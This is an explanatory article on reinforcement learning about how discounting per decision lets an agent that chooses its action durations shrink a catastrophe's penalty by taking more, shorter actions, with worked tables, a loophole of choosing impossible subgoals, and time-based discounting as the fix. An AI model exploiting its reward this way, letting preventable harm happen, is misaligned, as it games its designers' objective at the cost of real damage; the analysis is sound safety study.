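# How Time Discounting Can Let a Reinforcement-Learning Agent Dodge Penalties for Catastrophic Events, and Event-Specific Discounting as a Fix

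## What are discounting, long actions and layered control?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designers assign positive numbers to outcomes they want and negative numbers to outcomes they don't, and a catastrophe such as a collision can carry a very large penalty. Most agents also discount, which means they give less weight to rewards and penalties that are further in the future. This can cause a problem when the discount depends on how many decisions the agent makes before the penalty arrives, and the agent also chooses how long each action lasts. The agent can then make a coming disaster count for less by taking more, shorter actions before it, even though the disaster still happens at the same time.

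Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues raised this problem in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a preprint from November 2022. The preprint is mostly about how a machine under layered control can abandon a plan that new events have made outdated. They discuss catastrophes in two short paragraphs, where they argue that an agent could behave this way but don't show one that does.

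### Reward, return and the discount factor

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient, and chooses an action. The agent then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. This move can be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

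Actions can have effects long after the agent takes them, so an agent that looked only at its next reward would do badly. Learning algorithms aim instead at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with each one shrunk according to its delay. If r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on, the discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 counts as 990 if it lies one step ahead, as about 366 if it lies a hundred steps ahead, and as less than 7 at five hundred steps.

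An agent can't know its return in advance, because the return depends on chance and on future choices, but it can estimate the average, or expected, return. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent starts there and follows that policy. The action-value function gives the expected return if the agent takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards. Many algorithms learn estimates of these values and then favour the actions that have the highest estimates. A possible catastrophe affects the agent's choices by lowering the value of every state that may lead to it. The reduction equals the size of the penalty times its probability times its discount weight.

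The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. A reward that arrives at the horizon still keeps a little over a third of its weight, so the horizon is not a cut-off. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains it as proportional to the number of steps a reward takes to lose half its weight, which is about 69 for γ = 0.99. How many seconds or days a step lasts depends on the application.

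One reason to discount is to keep the total reward finite in a task that never ends. Without discounting, two quite different policies could both accumulate infinite reward, so comparing their totals wouldn't show which was better. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the discounted sum is finite. With rewards between 0 and 1, for example, no return can exceed 1/(1−γ). A task with a fixed end doesn't need discounting for this purpose, so its designer may set γ to 1.

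Another reason to discount is that the agent may not survive to collect later rewards. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) takes up a 1998 argument by Sozou. If something may cut the agent off at a known, constant rate λ, its chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), which equals γ^t when γ = e^(−λ). The discount factor γ can then be read as the probability that the episode continues for one more step, so γ = 0.99 means a 1% risk of ending at each step. Fedus and colleagues point out that a known, unchanging risk is a strong assumption, and that uncertainty about the rate leads to discount curves of a different shape.

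The last of the usual reasons is practical. Many algorithms improve their value estimates in rounds, replacing each estimate with the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. When the agent has an exact model of its environment, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Chen and colleagues derive from this that the number of rounds needed grows with the effective horizon. By their bound, cutting the error a hundredfold takes at most about 46 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99. A lower γ also tends to make learning more stable in large systems, and Fedus and colleagues note that researchers now tune γ as another training setting.

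That habit fits poorly with γ's role in defining the agent's objective. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, treats the discount factor as part of the objective and distinguishes it from the physical interval between samples. Both views are common, but the textbook's is better because the agent maximises the return that γ defines, whatever the engineer's reason for choosing its value. An engineer who lowers γ to speed up training also makes the agent give less weight to the distant future.

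### Actions that last

In the basic model every action takes exactly one step. People don't plan that way. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give the example of a traveller who decides to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to call a taxi, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift the telephone receiver. To let an agent work on several of these scales at once they introduced the option, a long action with three parts:

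- a policy to follow while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state;
- a set of states in which the agent may start it.

An option for opening a door, for instance, might have a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob. Its stopping condition would be that the door is open, and its starting set would be the states in which a door is present. Options can also time out after a fixed period. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

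A time instance is one tick of the original process, at which the environment changes and can give a reward. A decision step is one choice of action by the agent. That action may last for many time instances, and the number of time instances is its duration, d.

Long actions are attractive because they leave an agent fewer choices to learn. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), they may reduce a sequence of hundreds of elementary steps to a handful of decisions. Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid of four rooms connected by doorways. When the agent planned with single-cell moves, accurate values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of planning, so most of the grid still lacked accurate values after two rounds. When it planned with options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways, every state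 had an accurate value after two rounds. This was a favourable case because the goal was itself in a doorway. Long actions can also rule out the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues describe a ready-made skill for opening doors that fails on a stuck door, where a push and a jiggle would have worked.

When actions differ in length, a description of the problem has to include how long each one takes. The semi-Markov decision process adds this information to the basic model. Sutton and colleagues define it as a set of states, a set of actions, the expected discounted reward from taking each action in each state, and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time needed to reach it. They also showed that an ordinary Markov decision process with any fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process for an agent that chooses only among those options and lets each run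 to its end.

### Two levels of control

In subgoal-based control, a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper level sets goals for a lower level to reach, so long actions need not come from a fixed set. Bortkiewicz and colleagues use the example of a robot arm, where the upper level sets target positions for the joints and the lower level moves the joints to those targets. Each level learns its own policy from its own rewards. The upper level's rewards typically come from the task itself, such as returning a ball, while the lower level is rewarded for reaching the upper level's targets.

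In one earlier design, the upper level chose again once the lower level had reached the subgoal or used up a fixed number of actions. The lower level received a penalty of 1 for every step, so it learned to reach subgoals quickly. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, identified a flaw in this design. As the lower level gets faster during training, the same command takes less time, so an upper level that had learned to meet a moving ball at the right moment now gets the timing wrong.

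Their remedy, an algorithm named HiTS, has the upper level choose both a subgoal and the number of time steps in which to reach it. The lower level then stays in control for exactly that long, and earns a reward only if it is at the subgoal when the time is up. In a game-like task where the agent must set a platform moving at the right time in order to use it later, HiTS succeeded in about 86% of attempts, while the older design levelled off at around 40%. The important feature for this report is that the agent chooses the duration as part of the upper level's action.

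In Drawbridge, another of their test tasks, the agent controls a sailing ship that must pass under a bridge as soon as it opens. The ship has no brakes, so if it unfurls its sails too early, it runs into the closed bridge and loses all its momentum. The agent loses 1 point per time instance until the ship reaches the end of the river, and a failed voyage lasts 1,000 time instances. Bortkiewicz and colleagues later made the bridge open at random after 400, 500 or 600 time instances, so that the agent could no longer replay one memorised schedule. Their method compares the current subgoal with a fresh proposal at every time instance and drops the current one if the new one looks better or very different. The upper level can therefore control an action's duration in two ways, by choosing a short action at the outset or by cutting a long one short.

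### Two clocks

In a shorter, invented voyage of twelve time instances, the upper level chooses three actions, A, B and C. Each x marks a choice by the lower level.

```
Time instance     0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10  11  12
Lower level       x   x   x   x   x   x   x   x   x   x   x   x
Upper level       A                   B           C
Duration          |------ d = 5 ------|-- d = 3 --|---- d = 4 ----|
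```

Suppose the ship strikes the bridge at time instance 12, just as action C ends. The lower level made one choice per time instance, so for it the collision came after twelve time instances and twelve decision steps. The upper level made only three decisions in that time, and the formula for the return doesn't specify whether the exponent of γ should be twelve or three. Time-based discounting uses the number of time instances before the reward, while decision-step discounting uses the number of decisions. In the basic model, every action has a duration of 1, so the two numbers are always equal.

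The time between decisions has no fixed length either. In the tennis task of Gürtler and colleagues, one time instance is 10 milliseconds. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares robot controllers that decide every 32 milliseconds with controllers that decide every 128. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, survey applications in which decisions may come every millisecond or twice a day. They too explain discounting by survival, but they apply the risk per decision, so that after each decision the process continues to the next with probability γ. This agrees with a risk per unit of time if all decisions are equally far apart.

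The lift controller in *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) makes decisions at irregular moments, with a varying number of small steps in between. Its designers implemented and compared two methods of discounting. One discounts at every small step. The other simply adds up the rewards between one decision and the next and applies a single factor of γ per decision, however long the gap.

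Bortkiewicz and colleagues report that layered controllers usually discount by the number of decisions. Each level has its own time index, receives one reward per action, and multiplies by γ once for each further action. Their own method makes an assumption they call atypical, which is that rewards at every level belong to time steps of the original process and are discounted by those steps. Sutton and colleagues had already discounted options this way in 1999.

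## How can shorter actions make a penalty count for less?

Bortkiewicz and colleagues consider an agent that expects a catastrophe in Δ time instances and will take k actions before then. Time-based discounting multiplies the penalty by γ^Δ, and decision-step discounting multiplies it by γ^k. The agent can't change Δ, but it can raise k by taking shorter actions. Since γ is below 1, each extra action makes the penalty count for less under decision-step discounting. They conclude that a policy may learn to shorten its actions for this reason alone, which usually works against the purpose of the controller. The shortening incentive is the gain in discounted return from splitting the same stretch of time into more actions when a penalty lies ahead.

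### A penalty a hundred instances away

Suppose a penalty of 100 points lies 100 time instances ahead and γ is 0.97 per decision. Bortkiewicz and colleagues list this value for the upper level of HiTS in all but one of their test tasks. If the agent fills the time with five actions of 20 instances each, the penalty is multiplied by 0.97⁵, or 0.859, and lowers the return by 85.9 points. If the agent instead takes a hundred actions of one instance each, the penalty is multiplied by 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 0.048, and lowers the return by only 4.8 points.

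| Duration of each action | Decisions before the penalty | Weight | Points off the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.859 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.737 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.544 | 54.4 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.218 | 21.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.048 | 4.8 |

The agent could follow the same course in every row. With one-instance actions, it would choose "keep going" twenty times in place of each twenty-instance action. The disaster would still happen at the hundredth instance and do the same damage.

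If the agent can't prevent the disaster, short actions distort only its estimate of how bad the situation is. But it may have been able to avoid the disaster one decision earlier. Suppose entering the doomed state earns the agent 10 points. If five long actions would follow, entering lowers its return by about 73 points, so it stays out. If a hundred short actions would follow, entering raises its return by about 5 points, so it enters.

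### When the agent could have prevented it

In a variant of this example, the agent can prevent the catastrophe by giving up 20 points at the start, but not later. An agent that must use 20-instance actions prevents it, because a loss of 20 is better than a loss of 85.9. An agent that can choose its durations does best by taking one-instance actions and letting the catastrophe happen, which it counts as a loss of only 4.8. The designer cares about the actual damage, so letting the agent choose its durations raises the designer's loss from 20 points to 100.

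The agent correctly maximises the return that its designer wrote down. In general, it lets the catastrophe happen if it can fit in enough decisions beforehand to push Cγ^k, where C is the size of the penalty, below the reward it would lose by preventing the catastrophe. In this example it needs at least 53 decisions, so its actions must last less than 1.9 instances on average.

A larger penalty helps only up to a point. With a penalty of 1,000, the discounted loss is still about 48 even after a hundred one-instance actions, so the agent gives up the 20 to prevent the event. If the same event were 200 instances ahead, the loss would shrink to about 2 and the agent would again let it happen. Each tenfold increase in the penalty offsets the discounting from only about 76 more decisions.

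The example also depends on the agent losing its chance to avoid the disaster well before the disaster would happen. If it could still act at the last moment, it would wait until then and accept the loss of 20, because the alternative would be a loss of nearly 100. The harm therefore arises when the agent has to take precautions well in advance, as the ship in the Drawbridge task does once it has picked up speed.

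### What the incentive depends on

Shorter actions can make a penalty count for less only if the agent controls how long its actions last. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied controllers whose upper level chose a new action after a fixed number of time steps, usually ten. They applied γ once per upper-level decision, but the agent could not raise k because, with ten-step actions, an event 100 steps away was always ten decisions away.

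The length of an action still affects how far ahead such an agent looks, but the designer sets that length and can correct for it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026), which uses a simulated engine, notes that a fixed γ would give different horizons in physical time if the interval between decisions changed. It therefore chooses γ to keep the horizon the same. With decisions 10 time units apart and a desired horizon of 100 units, γ is 0.9. If an agent instead picks a new duration at every decision, its horizon keeps changing and no one adjusts γ to compensate.

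The incentive also exists only if γ is below 1. At γ = 1, a penalty keeps its full weight however many decisions come first. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models use this setting. When γ is just below 1, an agent gains little by choosing shorter actions. In *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021), Williams, Schlossman and colleagues trained an agent to guide a simulated space shuttle, with γ at 0.9999 and actions lasting 2 to 30 seconds. A penalty 100 seconds ahead would have been at most 50 decisions away and kept at least 99.5% of its weight.

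A γ below 1 gives an agent an incentive to shorten its actions only if γ applies once per decision. *Learning to Repeat* (Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran, 2017) lets the agent choose both an action and how many time steps to repeat it. The exponent of γ in its formula is the sum of those numbers of steps, so splitting a repeated action into two shorter ones does not change the weights of later rewards. Discounting by elapsed time therefore removes the problem, even for agents that choose how long their actions last.

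The catastrophe must also come at a time that doesn't depend on how many decisions the agent makes. A drawbridge that stays shut until time instance 400 meets this condition. A doctor's prescriptions might not if each new one carries its own risk of a dangerous reaction, because splitting one prescription into twenty would then add risk instead of pushing the disaster further away.

Finally, extra decisions have to be cheap. HiTS subtracts a fixed charge c from the upper level's reward each time it issues a subgoal. If the agent makes k decisions before the penalty and nothing happens afterwards, its return is

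−c(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) − Cγ^k = −c/(1−γ) + γ^k (c/(1−γ) − C).

When c equals C(1−γ), the bracket is zero and the number of decisions doesn't matter. The agent gains from extra decisions if the charge is smaller than this and loses if it is larger. The break-even charge is 3 points per decision for a penalty of 100, but 300 for a penalty of 10,000. Gürtler and colleagues tuned their charge for performance on each task, so it could be much too small when the penalty is for a rare catastrophe.

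A designer can also limit k directly. If every action must last at least d_min time instances, the agent can make at most Δ/d_min decisions before the event. In the example, a minimum of two instances allows 50 decisions and leaves a loss of 21.8. This is slightly more than the loss of 20 from prevention, so the agent prevents the event. If the event were 120 instances away, the loss would fall to about 16 and the agent would let the catastrophe happen. Gürtler and colleagues set a maximum duration in HiTS to keep the upper level from handing the whole task to the lower one, but their minimum is a single step.

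Capping the number of actions per episode has a similar effect. Bortkiewicz and colleagues set the upper level's cap between 5 actions (in Drawbridge) and 24 (in a reaching task with a robot arm). At γ = 0.97, a penalty keeps 86% of its weight after 5 decisions and 48% after 24. Discounting could therefore shrink a penalty far less in these experiments than in the example with a hundred decisions.

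### Other rewards can favour longer actions

Discounting per decision shrinks good outcomes as well as bad ones. Williams and colleagues considered a task in which the only reward is positive and comes at the end. If the agent reaches the end in H decisions, the reward has a weight of γ^(H−1), so the agent does better with fewer, longer actions. They welcomed this because long actions carried the shuttle through more of its possible states during training. Their trained agent mostly chose long actions, except when finely adjusting its course. The discount may not have been the main reason, though, because at γ = 0.9999, saving a hundred decisions raises the final reward's weight by only 1%.

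Some designers use this effect on purpose. In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent to research a question over several rounds, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They multiplied the reward by γ for each round, so a correct answer after 5 rounds earned more than one after 20. Their scheme had no negative rewards, so the agent could not reduce a penalty by adding rounds.

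Rewards that arrive throughout an action complicate matters, because the designer has to decide how to add them up. Nachum and colleagues sum all the rewards within an upper-level action without discounting and then apply γ once before the next action. Suppose an agent that can choose its durations works under this rule in a process that never ends and pays r points per time instance. If each of its actions lasts d instances, the return is

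d·r + γ·d·r + γ²·d·r + … = d·r/(1−γ).

With r = 1 and γ = 0.97, one-instance actions give a return of 33 and 20-instance actions give 667, so the agent gains by making its actions as long as possible. If it loses 1 point per instance instead, as the ship does in Drawbridge, the returns become −33 and −667, and it gains by making its actions short. Within each pair, time passes at the same rate and the environment gives the same reward per instance.

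A flat penalty of 1 point per decision has the opposite effect, because a long action receives the same penalty as a short one. The older design that HiTS improved on used this flat penalty at both levels. The next table compares these rules over 100 time instances, again with γ = 0.97.

| What the agent receives | Return with 5 actions of 20 | Return with 100 actions of 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
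| −100 at the end | −85.9 | −4.8 | Short actions |
| +100 at the end | +85.9 | +4.8 | Long actions |
| −1 per time instance, summed within each action | −94.2 | −31.7 | Short actions |
| +1 per time instance, summed within each action | +94.2 | +31.7 | Long actions |
| −1 per decision | −4.7 | −31.7 | Long actions |

A real task can combine several of these rewards, and the larger effect then determines whether short or long actions give the higher return. Suppose the agent collects a steady reward on its way to the 100-point penalty. Of the two plans in the table, the one with short actions gives the higher return if the steady reward is below about 1.3 points per instance, and the one with long actions does if it is higher. Whether an agent facing a catastrophe will shorten its actions therefore depends on its other rewards and on how the designer records them.

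In HiTS, Gürtler and colleagues discount rewards inside an action by the time since that action began, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues describe the discount from one action to the next as a single factor of γ. If γ is 0.97 in both places, a penalty at the end of five 20-instance actions has a weight of about 0.50. With a hundred one-instance actions, the weight falls to about 0.05. It is also about 0.05 with one action that lasts all hundred instances, because the penalty then comes very late within that action. Under this rule, the agent could reduce the penalty's weight by taking very short actions or one very long one, and the penalty would count most with medium-length actions.

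Gürtler and colleagues found a related loophole in the older design, which sometimes tested whether the lower level could reach its subgoal. If the test failed, the design penalised the upper level and left all later rewards out of the calculation. An upper level with losses ahead could therefore escape them by immediately choosing an impossible subgoal. Gürtler and colleagues closed this loophole in their own version by keeping the later rewards in the calculation.

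### Short actions can also be good control

An agent facing danger should often take short actions, since it can then react sooner. Nachum and colleagues point out that when an agent can observe the full state, a policy that decides at every step can be optimal. Long actions are therefore not needed for optimal behaviour, but they do help with learning. *Actor-Critic with variable time discretization via sustained actions* (2023) describes a method that starts training with long actions and later shortens them so that the agent can learn more dexterous behaviour.

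Agents also learn to use short actions where precision matters. In the tennis task of Gürtler and colleagues, the upper level issued more subgoals around when the racket met the ball, and fewer while the ball was far away. The shuttle agent of Williams and colleagues shortened its actions near the end of its flight, when it had to hit a target accurately. Short actions just before a hazard are therefore weak evidence that an agent is exploiting the discount.

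The two explanations differ on when an agent will take short actions. Better control is valuable when new information could change what the agent does next, but the shortening incentive applies at every moment before the penalty, because one extra decision multiplies the penalty by γ whether the agent makes it a second or an hour beforehand. Better control therefore doesn't explain why an agent would split a long, uneventful approach into short actions and make the same choice each time. It also doesn't explain why an agent would decline to give up 20 points to prevent 100 points of damage, since an agent with better control should prevent more of the disasters that are worth preventing.

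### The agent doesn't need to intend anything

An agent can learn to make a penalty count for less through discounting, even though the learning algorithm doesn't aim to do this. Training makes choices more likely when they lead to higher returns, whether the return is higher because the penalty is discounted more or because the agent does the task better.

The agent could also learn the plan of a hundred short actions gradually, because each split of a long action lowers the penalty slightly. If it starts with five long actions and splits one of them in two, it makes six decisions and the penalty falls from 85.9 to 83.3 points. Splitting another lowers it to 80.8. The agent would still have to try shorter actions often enough to detect the benefit, and a gain of two or three points could be hard to detect if other rewards vary widely. A particular algorithm may therefore not learn to use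 shorter actions, even though they reduce the penalty.

Discounting each step can change how many steps language models learn to take. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained with discounting gave shorter answers to mathematics problems than models trained without it, at about the same accuracy. The comparison used the discount setting that gave the shortest answers while preserving accuracy in training, so it shows what discounting can achieve rather than its typical effect. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate apps over many turns. A discount of 0.95 per turn shortened the agents' attempts, but they also failed more of the hard tasks, and they did better without discounting. In both cases success earned a positive reward, so the models gained by using fewer steps. If the outcome carried a penalty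 instead, they would gain by taking more steps before it.

The closest parallel involving penalties is in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small language model on four problems that it consistently failed to solve, so every response earned −0.5. Its responses grew longer during training. Fatemi and colleagues trace this to the training algorithm, which averages the loss over the length of the response, so a fixed penalty is spread more thinly when the response is longer. They call the extra length "not a deliberate reasoning strategy but a side effect of minimizing loss".

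The mechanism that Fatemi and colleagues found differs from the shortening incentive, because their analysis sets γ to 1. A failed response then has a return of −0.5 at any length, and the pressure towards longer responses comes only from how the algorithm computes its updates. With decision-step discounting, adding decisions before a penalty improves the return itself. A more accurate algorithm would remove the pressure in their analysis, but it would make an agent better at exploiting the discount.

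## What changes when rewards are discounted by elapsed time?

Bortkiewicz and colleagues remove the shortening incentive by making the exponent of γ count time instances at every level of control. Their rule rests on three assumptions about how a control problem divides into levels:

- An action at a higher level is one whole episode for the level below. The episode may end because the lower level reaches its goal or because time runs out.
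- Each level has its own discount factor. The highest level uses the one from the original problem, and lower levels usually have smaller ones because they don't need to look as far ahead.
- Each level has a reward for every time instance and discounts it by the number of instances until it arrives. At the highest level, these are the rewards of the original problem.

One advantage of discounting by elapsed time is that discount factors become comparable across levels. A factor of 0.99 gives the same horizon in time instances at any level. With decision-step discounting, two levels with the same γ could have very different horizons in time, because their decisions last for different lengths of time.

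### Why splitting an action no longer helps

Under time-based discounting, an action of duration d multiplies the weight of everything that comes after it by γ^d. If k actions fill the Δ instances before the catastrophe, their discounts multiply to

γ^(d₁) × γ^(d₂) × … × γ^(d_k) = γ^(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) = γ^Δ.

If the ship hits the bridge after three actions lasting 5, 3 and 4 instances, the collision has a weight of γ¹², the same as it would after twelve actions lasting one instance each.

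In the earlier example, a penalty of 100 points lay 100 instances ahead. With γ = 0.999 per instance, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues use for their time-based controllers, the penalty lowers the return by 90.5 points however those instances are divided into actions. An agent that could prevent the catastrophe by giving up 20 points would do so whether it used five actions or a hundred. It could still gain from discounting, but only by actually delaying the catastrophe.

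No other discount for an action's duration has this property. Suppose an action of duration d multiplies later rewards by some factor f(d). If splitting an action must never change the weight of what follows, then one action of length a + b has to give the same discount as an action of length a followed by one of length b:

f(a + b) = f(a) × f(b).

This means f(2) = f(1)², f(3) = f(2) × f(1) = f(1)³, and in general f(d) = f(1)^d. The designer can choose f(1), which is γ, and that choice determines all the other values of f.

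Decision-step discounting fails because it sets f(d) = γ for every duration, so f(2) is γ while f(1) × f(1) is γ². Discounting longer actions more heavily isn't enough either. With the factor 1/(1 + 0.01d), a penalty has a weight of 0.50 after a single action of 100 instances, 0.40 after five actions of 20, and 0.37 after a hundred actions of one instance. The agent would still gain by splitting the same time into more actions, though much less than before.

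The argument assumes that the discount depends only on how long each action lasts. A designer could also avoid the problem by setting a weight for each moment of the episode in advance, in any pattern, but the agent would then need to know the time as well as the state to value its choices correctly.

Sutton and colleagues built the same property into their definition of value in 1999. They defined the value of a policy that chooses among options as the value of the step-by-step behaviour it produces. One long "keep going" and twenty short ones produce the same behaviour, so they have the same value. Long actions therefore can't raise the best achievable return above what single-step actions allow. Decision-step discounting breaks this guarantee because a final reward counts for more when it follows fewer, longer actions.

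### Rewards inside an action

A long action can collect rewards while it is still running, and these need discounting as well. If an action lasts d instances, its total reward, measured from its start, should be

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(d−1)r_(d−1).

A designer might discount by elapsed time between actions but add up the rewards within each action without discounting them. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent receives 1 point per instance forever. With one-instance actions, the return is 100. With ten-instance actions, each action earns 10 points and the discount between actions is 0.99¹⁰, so the return is 10/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 104.6. The agent gains 4.6% by grouping its choices. With a single factor of 0.99 per decision instead, the ten-instance actions would return 1,000, so discounting by elapsed time between actions removes most of the distortion but not all of it.

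The same flaw affects penalties. If a penalty falls at the last instance of a ten-instance action, adding up the action's rewards without discounting treats the penalty as though it came nine instances earlier. This increases its weight by about 9%, and the agent can avoid the increase by starting a new action just before the penalty. The agent therefore still has a weak incentive to shorten the action during which the penalty falls, but it gains nothing by splitting earlier actions.

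When rewards are properly discounted within each action, each ten-instance action is worth 9.56 points and the total is exactly 100. The next table applies the full rule, with γ = 0.999, to rewards from the earlier comparison over 100 time instances.

| What the agent receives | Return with 5 actions of 20 | Return with 100 actions of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −100 at the end | −90.5 | −90.5 |
| +100 at the end | +90.5 | +90.5 |
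| −1 per time instance | −95.2 | −95.2 |
| +1 per time instance | +95.2 | +95.2 |
| −1 per decision | −4.8 | −95.2 |

In the last row, long actions still have an advantage because the number of decisions changes the reward itself, which no discount can correct. The penalty for each new subgoal in HiTS is an example. Taken literally, the assumption that the highest level receives only the original rewards rules out such penalties.

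The robot-control method in Li and Belta's *A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Persistent Time-Sensitive Tasks* (2016) shows how this can happen less deliberately. The method correctly discounts by γ to the power of an option's duration, but it gives the agent one lump reward per option, based on how well the option's whole path satisfied a written specification. The agent can run two options in turn or choose a ready-made combination of them. It receives two rewards for the separate options but only one for the combination, so the two choices can differ in value even when the robot follows the same path.

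### What "event-specific" refers to

In the "event-specific discounting" of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, an event is a finished action that the controller uses for training, recorded with the rewards gathered during it and the state that followed. Each event gets its own discount, γ^d, instead of sharing one "universal" γ. "Event" here does not refer to the "catastrophic event" that they discuss just before introducing the method.

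On the ship's voyage, the upper level produces three records, lasting 5, 3 and 4 instances. At γ = 0.999, their discounts are 0.995, 0.997 and 0.996, which multiply to 0.988, the discount for all twelve instances. A quiet stretch of river gets the same discount as an equally long stretch that ends in a collision. A designer could discount catastrophes less than other outcomes, but that would be a separate rule.

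The discount depends on how long an action actually lasted. If the upper level plans an action of 30 instances and abandons it after 12, the record gets a discount of γ¹². Bortkiewicz and colleagues call discounting by elapsed time an essential prerequisite for cutting actions short. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that under decision-step discounting, every interruption would add a decision and discount all later rewards and penalties further, even if the new plan were no better than the old one.

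The value of an action combines the reward collected during it with the discounted value of what comes next. For an agent that makes the best choice at each decision, Sutton and colleagues write this as

Q(s, o) = E[ R + γ^d max Q(s′, o′) ],

where Q(s, o) is the value of starting option o in state s, s′ is the state in which it stops, and the maximum is over the options o′ available there. This is the semi-Markov form of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a choice now to the values of the choices that follow. When every option lasts one instance, d is 1 and the ordinary equation returns. The E stands for an average over everything that chance can affect, which includes the duration.

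When an action's duration is uncertain, the agent must average the discounts for the possible durations, because discounting by the average duration gives the wrong answer. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an action lasts either 1 instance or 199, with equal probability. The average duration is 100 instances, which would give a discount of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. But the two possible discounts are 0.990 and 0.135, which average to 0.563. A penalty at the end of this action should count for more than one that always comes after 100 instances, since half the time it arrives after only one.

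### Moving a discount factor from one clock to the other

An engineer who switches to time-based discounting also has to change the value of γ. If actions last d instances and the old factor was γ per decision, the matching factor per instance is the d-th root, γ^(1/d). For the earlier value of 0.97 per decision, this gives:

| Duration of each action | Matching factor per instance | Effective horizon in instances |
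|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9700 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.9970 | 329 |
| 30 | 0.9990 | 985 |
| 100 | 0.9997 | 3,284 |

The same factor of 0.97 per decision step can therefore give real-time horizons that differ by a factor of 100, depending on the durations the agent chooses. If the agent varies those durations, no single factor per instance can reproduce decision-step discounting. With elapsed-time discounting, the engineer has to decide how far ahead the agent should look in real time, which the agent's choice of durations partly determined before.

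If γ stayed at 0.97, the penalty 100 instances ahead would lower the return by 4.8 points under every split, just as it did with a hundred short actions under the old rule. The agent would have no reason to shorten its actions, but it would always let the catastrophe happen rather than give up 20 points to prevent it. Time-based discounting stops the weight of a penalty from depending on how the agent divides up its time, but γ still determines whether that weight is large enough.

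Bortkiewicz and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999 per instance for the upper level of their time-based controllers in every task. This is equivalent to 0.97 per decision if actions last about 30 instances, or to the 0.99 they list for HiTS in the pendulum task if actions last about 10. In Drawbridge, a failed voyage lasts 1,000 instances and contains at most five actions, so its actions average at least 200 instances. For a 200-instance action, 0.97 per decision is equivalent to about 0.99985 per instance, which gives a horizon of about 6,600 instances instead of 1,000. Replacing one setting with the other can therefore change how far ahead the agent looks as well as whether it discounts by decision or by elapsed time, and either change could cause a difference in performance.

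### An older rule

Discounting by elapsed time is much older than layered controllers. In the early 1960s, researchers studying maintenance and stock control wanted to model systems that stay in each state for an irregular length of time. In *Markov-Renewal Programming*, Jewell (1962) set a discount rate per unit of time, so the discount on all later returns depends on how long the current transition takes. If all transitions take equally long, the equations reduce to those of an ordinary Markov decision process. Jewell also noted that when transition times vary, the discount depends on their whole distribution, as in the example of the action that lasts 1 or 199 instances.

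Jewell found that counting transitions and counting time can lead to different choices even without discounting. In a process that keeps returning to the same state, the policy with the largest reward per transition maximizes R, the reward for each return, while the policy with the largest reward per unit of time maximizes R/v, where v is the time each return takes. Suppose one way of running a machine earns 10 every five days and another earns 6 every two days. The first earns more per transition, but the second earns 3 a day rather than 2. Jewell called such disagreements "a disturbing feature" of the theory. The shortening incentive is a similar problem that arises with discounting, since there too the best choice depends on whether the designer counts decisions or time.

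Jewell also used the survival argument for discounting, attaching the risk to elapsed time rather than to decisions. The process has probability α·dt of stopping permanently in each short interval dt, where α is the discount rate. If a machine might fail permanently on any day, its operator can't lower the month's risk by making fewer decisions.

Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, reached the same rule from the time value of money. A payment at time t is worth e^(−αt) times the same payment today, and this factor equals γ^t if α = −ln γ. Howard also discounted income that arrives during a stay in a state. If a stay of length τ earns y dollars per unit of time, that income is worth y(1 − e^(−ατ))/α at the start of the stay. This is the continuous version of discounting rewards received during an action. Howard credits de Cani, Jewell and Schweitzer with finding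 some of the paper's results independently.

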